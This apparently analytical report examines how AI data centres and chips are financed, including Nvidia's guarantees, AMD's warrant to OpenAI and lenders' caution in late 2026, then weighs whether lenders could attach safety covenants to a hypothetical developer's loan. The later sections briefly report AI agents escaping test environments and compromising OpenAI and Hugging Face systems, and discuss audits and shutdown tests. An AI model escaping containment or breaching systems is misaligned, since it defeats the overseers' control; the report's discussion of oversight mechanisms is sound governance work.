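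Bankruptcy would slow the process further. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing generally stops creditors from seizing equipment without the court's permission and gives the company time to decide whether to keep a lease. Aircraft owners have a special right to take back their planes after 60 days unless the airline catches up on its payments. Chip owners have no such right, so SpaceX's lenders have weaker protection than the comparison with aircraft leasing suggests.

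Removing the equipment would take almost nine months at 20 racks a day, since $47.3 billion would buy up to 5,200 Vera Rubin racks at Foxconn's estimate of $9.1 million each. Workers would have to shut down each rack, drain its cooling system and disconnect its power and network cables before moving it. During the removal, the racks would earn nothing and, at a five-year life, would lose nearly $800 million of value each month.

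The buyer would also need somewhere to put the racks. At Foxconn's figure of about 280 kilowatts per rack, 5,200 racks would need nearly 1.5 gigawatts, more than all the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. Few companies could have that much power and liquid cooling available at short notice. The owner could sell the racks in smaller lots, but putting so many second-hand chips on the market would push down the price.

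The investors would usually do better to leave the racks where they are and find a new operator. That would save the cost of moving them, but the new operator would also need the old tenant's building, power contracts and probably some of its staff. Unless the tenant or a bankruptcy court agreed to hand those over, the vehicle could not run its $47 billion of chips.

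## What do chipmakers and cloud companies finance, and what do they get for it?

Chipmakers and cloud companies help their customers pay for chips and computing. In return they get sales, shares in fast-growing companies and, in one case, a campus reserved for their chips. Their guarantees matter most to a developer that wants its own cluster, because many lenders will finance a cluster only if a company with a strong credit rating has promised to pay.

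### Four ways to help a customer buy

A supplier can buy shares in its customer, or in a company that buys on the customer's behalf. In 2025, Nvidia was reportedly ready to invest up to $2 billion in the special-purpose vehicle that would buy its chips and lease them to xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal*, Nvidia would get the sale and a foothold in one of the largest American training sites, and xAI would get priority access to scarce chips.

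In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan 50 times as large, a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By August 2026, Nvidia's investments in all frontier AI developers came to nearly $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI can have received no more than half of the planned sum by then.

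AMD, a rival chipmaker, instead offered its own shares to its customer. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the SEC, describes a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages, starting when AMD delivers the first gigawatt of chips and ending when OpenAI has bought six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

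If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares stood at $600, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion. That is $16 billion per gigawatt bought, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for a gigawatt's servers and networks. In effect the warrant is a large discount, which AMD's other shareholders pay for by owning a smaller part of the company. AMD gets a binding order for the first gigawatt and gives OpenAI a strong reason to order five more. Purchases by approved third parties also count, so OpenAI can earn shares when another company buys AMD chips for it.

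A supplier pays no cash up front when it gives a guarantee. The largest guarantee is Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Reuters, 2026). SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing the campus. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The final version covers part of the rent and power payments and a minimum value for the site, according to a report carried by Euronext.

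The guarantee covers nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, each on a 20-year lease. It takes effect for each building once that building is ready for service, and the first is due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in January 2028. Nvidia's possible losses rise as buildings open and fall as OpenAI pays its rent, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

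In exchange, the campus will hold only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions, according to Nvidia commentary quoted by Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could include 1.5 million of its chips and bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, according to the investor news service Webull. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so a single generation could earn it more than $110 billion in gross profit. That exceeds its maximum loss on the guarantee, and OpenAI may replace the chips several times in 20 years. But the profit figure relies on Nvidia's own revenue estimate, and OpenAI still has to find the money for the chips.

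Other suppliers have made similar promises. Google has guaranteed rent that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owes to data center owners, and received rights to buy shares in those owners. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, used its own credit to back Anthropic. *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026) compares that deal to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment.

Cloud companies also invest in developers that rent from them. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $269 billion on cloud services from them and Microsoft. The investments may also have won Amazon and Google a customer for their own chips. Google gained a major buyer for its TPUs, and Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* suggests that Anthropic built its systems to run on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because only Google and Amazon could fund them.

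### Following the money around one loop

Critics call deals like these circular financing, because a supplier's money goes out as an investment and comes back as a sale. The xAI vehicle shows how much of the money actually makes that trip. Suppose the vehicle raised the full $20 billion in the 2025 plan and spent all of it on Nvidia equipment:

1. Nvidia pays $2 billion into the vehicle for shares.
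2. Other shareholders put in about $5.5 billion, and lenders about $12.5 billion.
3. The vehicle pays Nvidia $20 billion for chips that cost about $5 billion to make.
4. xAI pays rent to the vehicle, which repays the lenders and then pays its shareholders, including Nvidia.

Nvidia's own money would fund only a tenth of its $20 billion in sales. The other $18 billion would come from investors who could have put it elsewhere. Nvidia would still gain $13 billion even if its shares in the vehicle became worthless.

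If Nvidia had supplied the whole $20 billion, it would have reported the same sales, but its only return would have been shares in the vehicle. No outside investor would have judged whether the chips were worth buying.

Even with outside money, the loop may not last, because the vehicle's investors still depend on xAI's rent, which has to come from paying customers or from the rest of SpaceX. Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of how much end customers pay. According to Observer, Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. Customers therefore paid it about $1.77 for every dollar it spent on these, so most of the money Anthropic paid its suppliers could have come from outside the loop.

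The investors' money mainly pays for growth. Anthropic's future commitments are many times its present revenue, and 79 percent of that revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Those customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can reduce its commitments.

### Trade credit or hidden weakness?

Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for their products. General Motors and General Electric both built large lending businesses, and the customers who borrowed from them still wanted the products. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, similarly defends Nvidia's support for its customers. In The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, she acknowledges that some people will call the support circular, but says that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal.

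There is good evidence that demand for computing is strong. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) says that few neoclouds still offer one-year rentals, and that some ask customers to pay the full price in advance. According to the article, smaller buyers want chips and can pay for them, but lack the credit ratings that lenders look for. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and advice to lenders in this market and so gains if such lending grows.

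Nvidia can also afford its guarantees for now. It could owe at most $118 billion under them and had paid nothing by November, according to ABC Color. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October, so two such quarters would cover the maximum.

Nvidia's financial support for buyers may be hiding weakness. Stratechery argues that it amounts to a price cut, since it makes borrowing cheaper for buyers by putting Nvidia's own profits at risk. In some deals, Nvidia guarantees up to 25 percent of the equipment's residual value. An ordinary discount would lower Nvidia's reported revenue immediately, but a guarantee shows up as a loss only if something goes wrong. Nvidia may need to offer this help because TPUs and Trainium chips probably cost less.

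Nvidia's customers are also taking longer to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that the average time to payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter that ended in July, when unpaid bills reached $63 billion. By late October, unpaid bills had reached $81 billion, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). Given October's higher sales, that implies an average of about 64 days. Perera cautions that the increase does not show that any customer paid late, and longer terms may be part of what Nvidia offers new buyers.

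Tunguz saw another warning in the July figures. Sales to hyperscalers grew by 13 percent over the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew by 25 percent. If growth in sales to the richest customers was slowing, Nvidia might be using credit to make up the difference. The pattern reversed in the next quarter, when sales to hyperscalers grew by 23 percent and sales to the rest grew by 18 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

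Over a full year, though, Nvidia has come to rely much more on its other customers. Their quarterly purchases nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, and that increase made up about $31 billion of the $56 billion rise in data center sales. These customers include the neoclouds that Nvidia supports and industrial companies that may need no help. The published totals do not separate them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth depends on Nvidia's credit.

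The evidence so far fits trade credit better than a hidden collapse. But if demand for computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as customers stopped paying, its guarantees came due and its shares in customers lost value. Pre-tax gains on shareholdings added $7.8 billion to its profit in the July quarter, equal to about 13 percent of its after-tax net income. Hoffman points out that General Motors and General Electric nearly failed in 2008 because of their lending businesses.

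### How a backstop moves the lending decision

Nishball and colleagues say that lenders to neoclouds generally want a hyperscaler to either sign a long rental contract or provide a backstop. A neocloud that rents to many smaller customers has neither, so Nvidia began offering its own backstop, typically for six years. If the neocloud can't find customers, Nvidia will rent the chips itself at prices agreed in advance. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above those prices.

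Nishball and colleagues give an example in which the guaranteed price starts at $3.68 an hour per chip and averages $2.36 over the six years. Customers pay $6.75 in the first year, and Nvidia takes 40 percent of the amount above the guaranteed price.

| First year, per chip-hour | Customers rent the chips | Nobody else rents them |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud receives | $5.52 | $3.68 |
| Nvidia's position | Receives $1.23 | Pays $3.68 and gets the use of the chip |
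| Price the lender relies on | $3.68 | $3.68 |

Lenders set the size of the loan as if Nvidia were the only customer. They want a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.3 at the guaranteed prices, so a neocloud with $130 million a year left after running costs could borrow about $420 million for five years at 6 percent. The lender does not need to know who the real customers are, because Nvidia, which has one of the highest credit ratings of any company, has promised to cover the loan payments if those customers disappear.

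In the example, the backstop lowers the neocloud's yearly return from 40.7 percent to 25.4 percent. But only a neocloud that can borrow without Nvidia's help can earn the higher return, and Nishball and colleagues say that lenders have almost no appetite for deals that no hyperscaler supports. Even a leading neocloud would pay about 10 percent interest on an unsecured loan.

Lenders still choose whether to lend, but their choice depends mostly on whether they trust Nvidia. Nvidia decides which neoclouds to support and negotiates terms with each one. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* reports that Kress promised to be "disciplined and selective". A company that lenders would otherwise reject can borrow with Nvidia's approval, but may get nothing without it.

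The same thing has happened in Ohio, where SB Energy told the SEC that its ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia's guarantee, according to Perera. Its tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and the OpenAI company behind the lease has no investment-grade rating. Nvidia also holds an option over the remaining 3.75 gigawatts of the campus (Nvidia, 2026), which it can use at its sole discretion, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*. If SB Energy can't find another guarantor, Nvidia will effectively decide whether the site reaches its full size.

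Nvidia has less say after it signs. If the tenant misses a payment, the landlord must notify Nvidia, which gets its own period in which it can choose to pay the rent and keep the lease in force. Later, Nvidia can check the landlord's claim and may choose a remedy. These rights could give it real influence over the site of a developer that had run out of money. But they depend on a default, so they would not help Nvidia restrain a developer that paid on time.

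The guarantee also does not automatically pass to a buyer of the building. Perera found that a landlord can sell the building and keep the right to any payments from Nvidia. A lender to the new owner would then rely only on OpenAI's rent and the building, so it would have to assess OpenAI's credit itself.

### Who must approve a site outside the cloud?

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, wants to leave its cloud company and build its own $10 billion cluster, and its lenders ask for a backstop. Most companies with both the money and a reason to provide one are chipmakers or cloud companies. Marlow may end up asking the company whose cloud it wants to leave, or the chipmaker that supplies that cloud.

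As Anthropic moves toward its own clusters, it depends on two of its shareholders for its leased TPUs, because Google designs the chips and Broadcom supported the financing. OpenAI will depend on Nvidia for both the guarantee and the chips at its Ohio campus. SB Energy will own and operate the buildings, so OpenAI may still not fully own the cluster.

A guarantor still has much less control than a cloud company, because its best chance to refuse comes before it signs. It could ask for continuing rights, but Marlow would look for a guarantor that asked for less.

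A refusal would work only if all or nearly all suppliers agreed to it. OpenAI already has support from both Nvidia and AMD, and either would gain if the other refused. Switching chips takes time and engineering work, but Stratechery notes that Anthropic has not depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for years, and that OpenAI is moving away from it for running its models.

The hold also varies widely between companies. It is strongest over neoclouds and developers without an investment-grade rating, such as OpenAI. It is weak over SpaceX, which leased about $47 billion of Nvidia equipment on its own credit, and over Anthropic as long as it has more cash than its near-term commitments require. Hyperscalers hardly need a supplier's guarantee. Nvidia's influence over neoclouds may also fade, since Nishball and colleagues expect lenders to learn to judge neoclouds' credit without a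 guarantee.

No supplier is known to have used its position in any of these deals to demand safer AI. The conditions the companies have described are commercial. Kress says Nvidia's backstops take effect only if its partners can build and deliver the infrastructure. AMD's warrant depends on purchases, AMD's share price and other technical and commercial conditions. If AMD ends the supply agreement early "for cause", it can cancel shares that OpenAI has not yet earned, but a dangerous model would count as cause only if it also involved a breach of that agreement.

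Vendor financing may weaken finance as a check on AI. Nvidia's backstop program, which is partly meant to spread computing beyond a few large buyers, helps companies get loans that lenders would otherwise have refused on credit grounds. Those refusals would also have limited who could build a large cluster.

A supplier that refused on safety grounds would give up a very profitable sale, and outsiders might not believe its reason. Google and Amazon develop their own AI models, so if either withheld money from Anthropic over a dangerous model, it would also hold back a competitor.

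## What happened when lenders grew cautious in autumn 2026?

From July 2026, lenders to AI data centers charged more, asked for better terms and turned some borrowers away. Neoclouds and smaller data center developers had the most trouble, but in a single week of November, SpaceX and Anthropic both raised more than they had planned. In published accounts, lenders gave many reasons for their caution, but the danger of the AI itself was not among them.

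### From discounts to refusals

The change showed first in high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies rated below investment grade. All four high-yield data center bonds sold between July and late September went at a discount, meaning for less than the sum to be repaid, compared with three of the ten sold in the previous twelve months. These counts are Morgan Stanley's, as given in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, 董's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

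The discounts were small. In mid-August, the developer Zenith Arc sold bonds at 99.5 cents on the dollar for a data center that the trading firm Jane Street will rent. In September, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents, a discount that cost it about $35 million. It also agreed to pay 7.875 percent interest and to repay part of the principal before the bonds mature. Investors wanted a higher return for the risk that construction would go wrong, even though Meta's credit would normally have reassured them. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* presented the sale as a sign that bond markets were becoming stricter with lower-rated borrowers.

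Later in September, Oracle alarmed lenders with a force-majeure notice about a data center in New Mexico that a Blue Owl affiliate is developing for it. A force-majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. The site's power supply was late, and Oracle wanted to defer its payments if the project was delayed. Banks had lent $18 billion for the site. People familiar with the loan said it was well structured and that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came, according to 董. One banker still expected some banks to demand stronger protection or reconsider the risk.

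No major deal had collapsed at that point. Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, said that many companies were racing to open as much capacity as they could and cared less about the cost of financing.

Borrowing became harder in October. Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds until some yielded about 15 percent, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. For *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, published October 28, Bloomberg spoke with more than 30 bankers, money managers and others working on data center deals. All of them said that raising money had become significantly harder than a few months earlier. Bloomberg also counted at least 18 data center financings with yields of 10 percent or more in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets, which serve riskier borrowers. By early November, banks were examining AI projects more closely even when companies such as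 Anthropic and Google guaranteed the loans, SGGP reported.

New AI debt worldwide may have fallen sharply, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI*, a post on Parekh's newsletter (Parekh, 2026). But a few large deals can swing a monthly total, and SpaceX's chip notes alone, sold in November, came to nearly twice the September figure.

### Why lenders held back

Many lenders feared that customers would end their contracts early. A data center loan relies on years of rent, and some contracts let the customer leave if the building is late. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had turned down a deal because the customer could back out after a three-month delay. Lawyers at a large firm had seen contracts with a limit of 180 days. Delays that long are realistic. In late November, S&P downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute, a data center developer, because late power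 lines had pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

Other lenders had lent as much as they could to the sector. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said that it was close to its limit and that selling a loan, or passing the risk to someone else, could take five months. Until the sale or transfer is complete, the bank can't use that capacity for a new borrower. Some insurers that take on part of the risk of these loans had already told the broker Willis Towers Watson that they were at or near their limits. ING, a Dutch bank, tried to sell $500 million of data center loans, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. These limits shut out good borrowers as well as bad ones because they depend on what the lender already holds.

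Lenders also worried that chips would lose their value before borrowers had repaid the loans. Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares, told analysts that his firm would not take part in chip loans because he did not know how to judge how quickly the technology would depreciate. Semafor reported that chip loans were the hardest hit of the data center debt on sale, according to Infobae. One investor attributed this to fear that the loans would outlast the technology behind them.

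Rising interest rates reduced what a project could borrow. Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist, said that the highest-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5 percent at the start of 2026 and nearly 7 percent by October. Rents are often fixed for years, which keeps owners from passing on the higher cost. Suppose a data center earns $100 million a year after running costs and its lenders want $1.35 of income for every dollar of interest. Ignoring repayments of principal, it could borrow about $1.48 billion at 5 percent but only $1.06 billion at 7 percent. The owner would have to find the other $420 million elsewhere or build something smaller. Projects with weak credit had even less room to borrow. 董 describes some that need to earn 12 percent, and Bloomberg found that the neocloud Volta was paying more than 11 percent on a $5 billion loan.

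Falling share prices made borrowing even harder, because a company that cannot sell shares has less of its own money to support a loan. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reported on December 2 that AI companies' bonds and shares had been falling together since October, as investors doubted that the buildings would pay for themselves soon enough. The Australian neocloud Firmus shelved a share offering of up to $5.5 billion in October. By late November, it was discussing about $4 billion of debt, down from a target of $7.5 billion two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO*.

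Once yields start to rise, a lender has a good reason to wait even if the borrower is sound. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained that companies and their banks were willing to sell each new bond at a higher yield, which lowered the price of the bonds investors had just bought. Investors who expect this hold off, which pushes yields up further.

All of these reasons concern repayment, the lender's own limits or the market price of debt, and some would have applied equally to a loan for a warehouse.

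### Who went without, and who didn't

Ares refused most broadly, staying out of chip loans altogether. Carlyle, another investment firm, passed on several recent data center deals because it wanted a more varied portfolio. KKR avoided data centers in remote places, where the building might be hard to reuse after the lease ended. Oaktree's co-chief executive, Armen Panossian, said the firm had become very cautious, and listed technological change, construction delays, permits and power among the risks.

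QTS, a data center operator owned by Blackstone, sought about $800 million from insurers and similar investors but settled for about $300 million. Some investors disliked the price and some already held a lot of QTS debt, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. QTS could have raised more by paying investors more, but Blackstone did not want to set an expensive precedent for its other companies. QTS also didn't need the money urgently, because the sale was meant to refinance a bank loan that could stay in place.

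Nebius could not complete a high-yield bond sale in September after investors turned it down. About a month later, in October, it replaced the money with a $3.5 billion asset-backed loan from Citigroup to pay for data centers and chips.

SpaceX had a much easier time, even though the cost of insuring its debt against default had reached a record in October. Investors ordered more notes than were available in its $44 billion chip sale in November. CNA reported that BlackRock, Goldman Sachs' asset management arm and accounts that KKR advises committed money early. So KKR's clients bought SpaceX's chip debt while KKR was choosy about remote buildings. Goldman Sachs also helped sell Volta's loan, which needed a steeper discount and higher interest to attract buyers.

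Anthropic was selling shares, so lenders' caution didn't affect it directly, but it does affect the companies that guarantee Anthropic's obligations. Of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, Broadcom had the highest median bond spread, at 1.23 percentage points, and investors said its large guarantee of Anthropic's leases distinguished it from the others.

Reuters compared how much spreads had risen over three months on 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The last column shows what the same rise would cost on a new loan of $10 billion.

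| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest per year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | $15 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Data center projects | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $178 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 points | $557 million |

The increase in borrowing costs would barely affect the hyperscalers with the most cash. A company pays nothing extra on bonds it has already sold, so the increase does the most harm to businesses that constantly need new loans.

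The customer's credit also made a large difference. Spreads rose by 0.61 points on the bonds of Black Pearl Compute, which rents its data center to Amazon, and by 2.90 points on those of Galaxy, which rents its Helios campus to CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's own borrowing shows the same gap. On November 25, one of its unsecured bonds yielded 18 percent, and the price of default insurance implied a more than 70 percent chance that the company would default within five years. That same week, its banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan to buy chips for Meta at about 7 to 7.5 percent, and investors had already shown interest in roughly the whole amount (The Business Times, *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*). CoreWeave expected the loan to cover more than 90 percent of the cost of the equipment. Despite the company's high default risk, investors were willing to finance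 its next cluster as long as Meta was renting it.

The refusals therefore mainly affected companies that do not train frontier models, though they could still slow developers that rent from those companies. CoreWeave said in November that it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027, which leaves it more dependent on customers with strong credit. Elon Musk warned in October that hundreds of neoclouds might fail for lack of new funding. If that happened, the most likely buyers of their chips would be companies with cash, over which lenders have the least influence.

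Large borrowers could later run into a different limit, because even a lender who trusts Nvidia or Google will at some point not want to take on more of their risk. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, warned that many projects rely on promises from the same few companies. The SpaceX sale shows that investors had not reached that limit with SpaceX in November.

### What the central banks warned about

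The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that AI financing was growing very fast in a form that was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which made trouble in one place more likely to spread to another. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported that some private credit funds had become choosier about AI deals, and that the Bank had pointed out that stress at one company can affect the terms for similar projects. CoreWeave's fall is an example of this. One investment-grade bond manager told Bloomberg that the reaction had shown how heavily these debts rely on the same collateral.

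The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In September, its Financial Policy Committee had cited a JP Morgan estimate that debt would pay for about $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030 (ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*). By early December, AI-related debt sales for 2026 had reached just over $500 billion, according to Reuters. Reaching JP Morgan's total would take roughly $900 billion in each of the next four years, so lenders would have to be much more willing than they were in the autumn.

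Bloomberg's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports that in March, before the tightening, three BIS officials warned that off-balance-sheet deals with private credit firms were tying the hyperscalers more closely to investors outside the banking system. SGGP reports that the BIS was also concerned about banks that lend to both a project and the investors who hold its debt. Such a bank could lose money on both loans if the project failed.

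These warnings are about losses to the financial system, and a regulator who acted on them would probably restrain lending to AI as a whole, including to careful developers. Regulators also took different approaches. Japan's financial regulator increased its supervision of loans to AI data centers, while China's central bank encouraged lending to AI companies with little collateral. On the day of its warning, the Bank of England also announced plans to cut lenders' capital requirements, which would free about £100 billion for lending. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, say the plans were aimed at British banks that lend mostly at home, so little of that money may reach AI.

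### Did anyone refuse over safety?

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and OpenAI paused some of its training. The Bank of England wrote in November that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups. It treated this as a cyber and operational risk to banks and markets, separate from the risk that AI borrowers would not repay. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation on testing models before and after release, but did not suggest a role for lenders.

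No published evidence shows that the incidents or the pauses changed a lending decision. None of the lenders in Bloomberg's October report mentioned them, and neither did Ares, Carlyle or the investors who spoke to Reuters in December. Lenders may have had doubts they did not share with reporters. The pauses could also have affected lending indirectly, since a developer that delays a model may earn less. Bloomberg did list confusion over OpenAI's revenue projections among the events that unsettled the market, but nobody quoted in its report linked that confusion to safety.

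The differences in what borrowers paid don't suggest a safety motive either. Zenith Arc had to offer a discount on a data center for a trading firm, while SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models, sold the largest chip financing to date. The $500 million of loans ING put up for sale included only $25 million tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank.

Lenders did react quickly to a question about who would use the chips when the US government raised it. In November, Washington announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a license to buy advanced American AI chips. Data centers anywhere that already rented a lot of computing to Chinese firms had 90 days to get a separate license. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes what followed within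 about a week:

- Some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, while they made further checks.
- One bank dropped out of a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data center that serves Alibaba.
- At least one fund declined to join a $300 million loan for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use.

These lenders already knew who the end users were, and the new rule gave them a financial reason to care. A data center without a license could lose its chips or its main customer, and then lose the rent that repays the loan. S&P's analysts expected lenders in the region to stay cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, thought the rule would slow construction but not stop it.

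## Could lenders and investors make safety a condition of their money?

A lender can require a safety audit as easily as it requires insurance, because lenders and borrowers can agree to almost any lawful term. Judging by their published terms, none of the AI loans and leases described so far does so. An audit requirement would give the lender the most leverage over money it had not yet paid out, and very little if the borrower could get the same money from another lender without an audit.

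### When can each funder act?

| Lever | Who holds it | What it could stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing before signing | Lenders, share buyers, guarantors | The whole cluster, if nobody else pays | At once |
| Conditions on each payout | Lenders whose loan pays out in stages | Chips not yet bought | Days |
| Covenants on use, audits or incidents | Lenders, lessors, guarantors | Nothing directly, but a breach gives the funder rights | As fast as the borrower reports |
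| Default and termination | Usually lenders with more than half of the loan | Cash, then the machines | Days for cash, months for machines |
| Insurance | Insurers | Cover that the loan requires | Usually at the yearly renewal |
| Board seats | Directors | Any project | Days |
| Shareholder votes | Shareholders | Mergers and some share sales | Weeks to a year |

A funder can refuse most easily before it signs, but there are usually other funders. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that seventeen banks share Anthropic's $15 billion credit line. That averages less than $900 million each, so the others could probably have covered the share of one bank that objected to Anthropic's models.

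A lender that pays out a loan in stages can stop the next payment within days, but only while it still has money to pay out. That period was about five months for CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0, and SpaceX's chip notes had none.

A safety covenant would last as long as the debt. It could forbid training runs above a certain size until an outsider had tested the previous model, or require the borrower to report serious incidents within three days. SpaceX's lenders have already tried to restrict how a borrower uses its chips, though only to protect their collateral.

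A clause requiring borrowers to report serious incidents would need careful wording. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, the agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lenders could have gone uninformed for two months unless the clause also covered warning signs that nobody could yet explain.

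Insurers could influence a developer's safety practices only if lenders required the developer to carry liability cover for harm its models cause. Ordinary property insurance pays for a fire in the data center, and the insurer has little reason to ask what the chips compute. A liability insurer would have to judge the risk from the models, and if it declined to renew, the developer would breach the loan unless it found another insurer. But an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of damage has no financial reason to prevent the next $50 billion. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. If few insurers sold liability cover for AI harm, lenders would probably drop the requirement.

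A board can stop a training run the same day it decides to. An investor with a board seat gets one vote on that decision and sees the company's plans early, but its representative, as a director, must act for the company and all its shareholders. Investors without a seat have only their shareholder votes, which count for little at a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority.

### A safety covenant for Marlow

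Suppose the lenders pay out Marlow's $8 billion loan in four stages of $2 billion, and Marlow adds $500 million of its own money each time. Before each payout, an outside auditor must certify three facts:

- Marlow has completed an agreed list of tests for dangerous abilities on its newest model.
- It has reported every case in which an AI system got out of its test environment.
- Its staff have shown the auditor that they can shut down a running system.

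The last item comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who argue that nobody should count on a power to stop an AI system until someone has used that power or tested it in front of an independent observer.

If the auditor refuses the certificate, the lenders do not pay. If Marlow still has no certificate after 90 days, it has broken a covenant, and the lenders can declare a default.

At Bernstein's price of about $82,000 per chip, each payout covers roughly 30,000 chips. If the auditor refuses to sign before the third payout, Marlow will already have about 61,000. A training run that takes 90 days on 100,000 chips would take about five months on those, assuming speed scales perfectly with the number of chips. Withholding the rest of the money would therefore delay Marlow's next model but not prevent it. After the fourth payout, the lenders have no money left to withhold and can only threaten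 to declare a default.

The certificate would therefore have the most effect at the first payout, before Marlow has any chips of its own. But unless Marlow has trained a model on rented machines, it may not yet have one worth testing.

### Who decides that Marlow has broken the covenant?

The lenders could decide for themselves, but few of them have staff who could interpret the tests, and a lender that wrongly declared a default might have to pay damages. Marlow could certify itself, as borrowers commonly do for financial covenants, but it would then be judging its own compliance.

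An outside auditor is the better choice if Marlow can't fire it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare bank supervisors with the evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit. The supervisors have three advantages: the bank can't stop paying them, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can act as well as report. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a shared fund, run by an independent body, to pay the evaluators of AI laboratories. In a single loan, the lenders could choose the auditor and send Marlow the bill, as lenders to large construction projects often do with an independent engineer.

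The auditor would also need a standard to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Under either plan, a lender could check whether Marlow held a valid certificate.

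Ball's plan would also give lenders a commercial reason to ask for certification, because certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Marlow would be less likely to lose money in court and so more likely to repay. But lenders would care less about misuse itself, since Marlow would be liable for less of the harm.

A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory could negotiate exceptions that covered everything important, or write the list of triggers so that none ever applied. A body run by the laboratories themselves would be especially open to this. Rosenbacke and colleagues also have an interest here, since three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions.

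### Would a lender call a default on a loan that Marlow is repaying?

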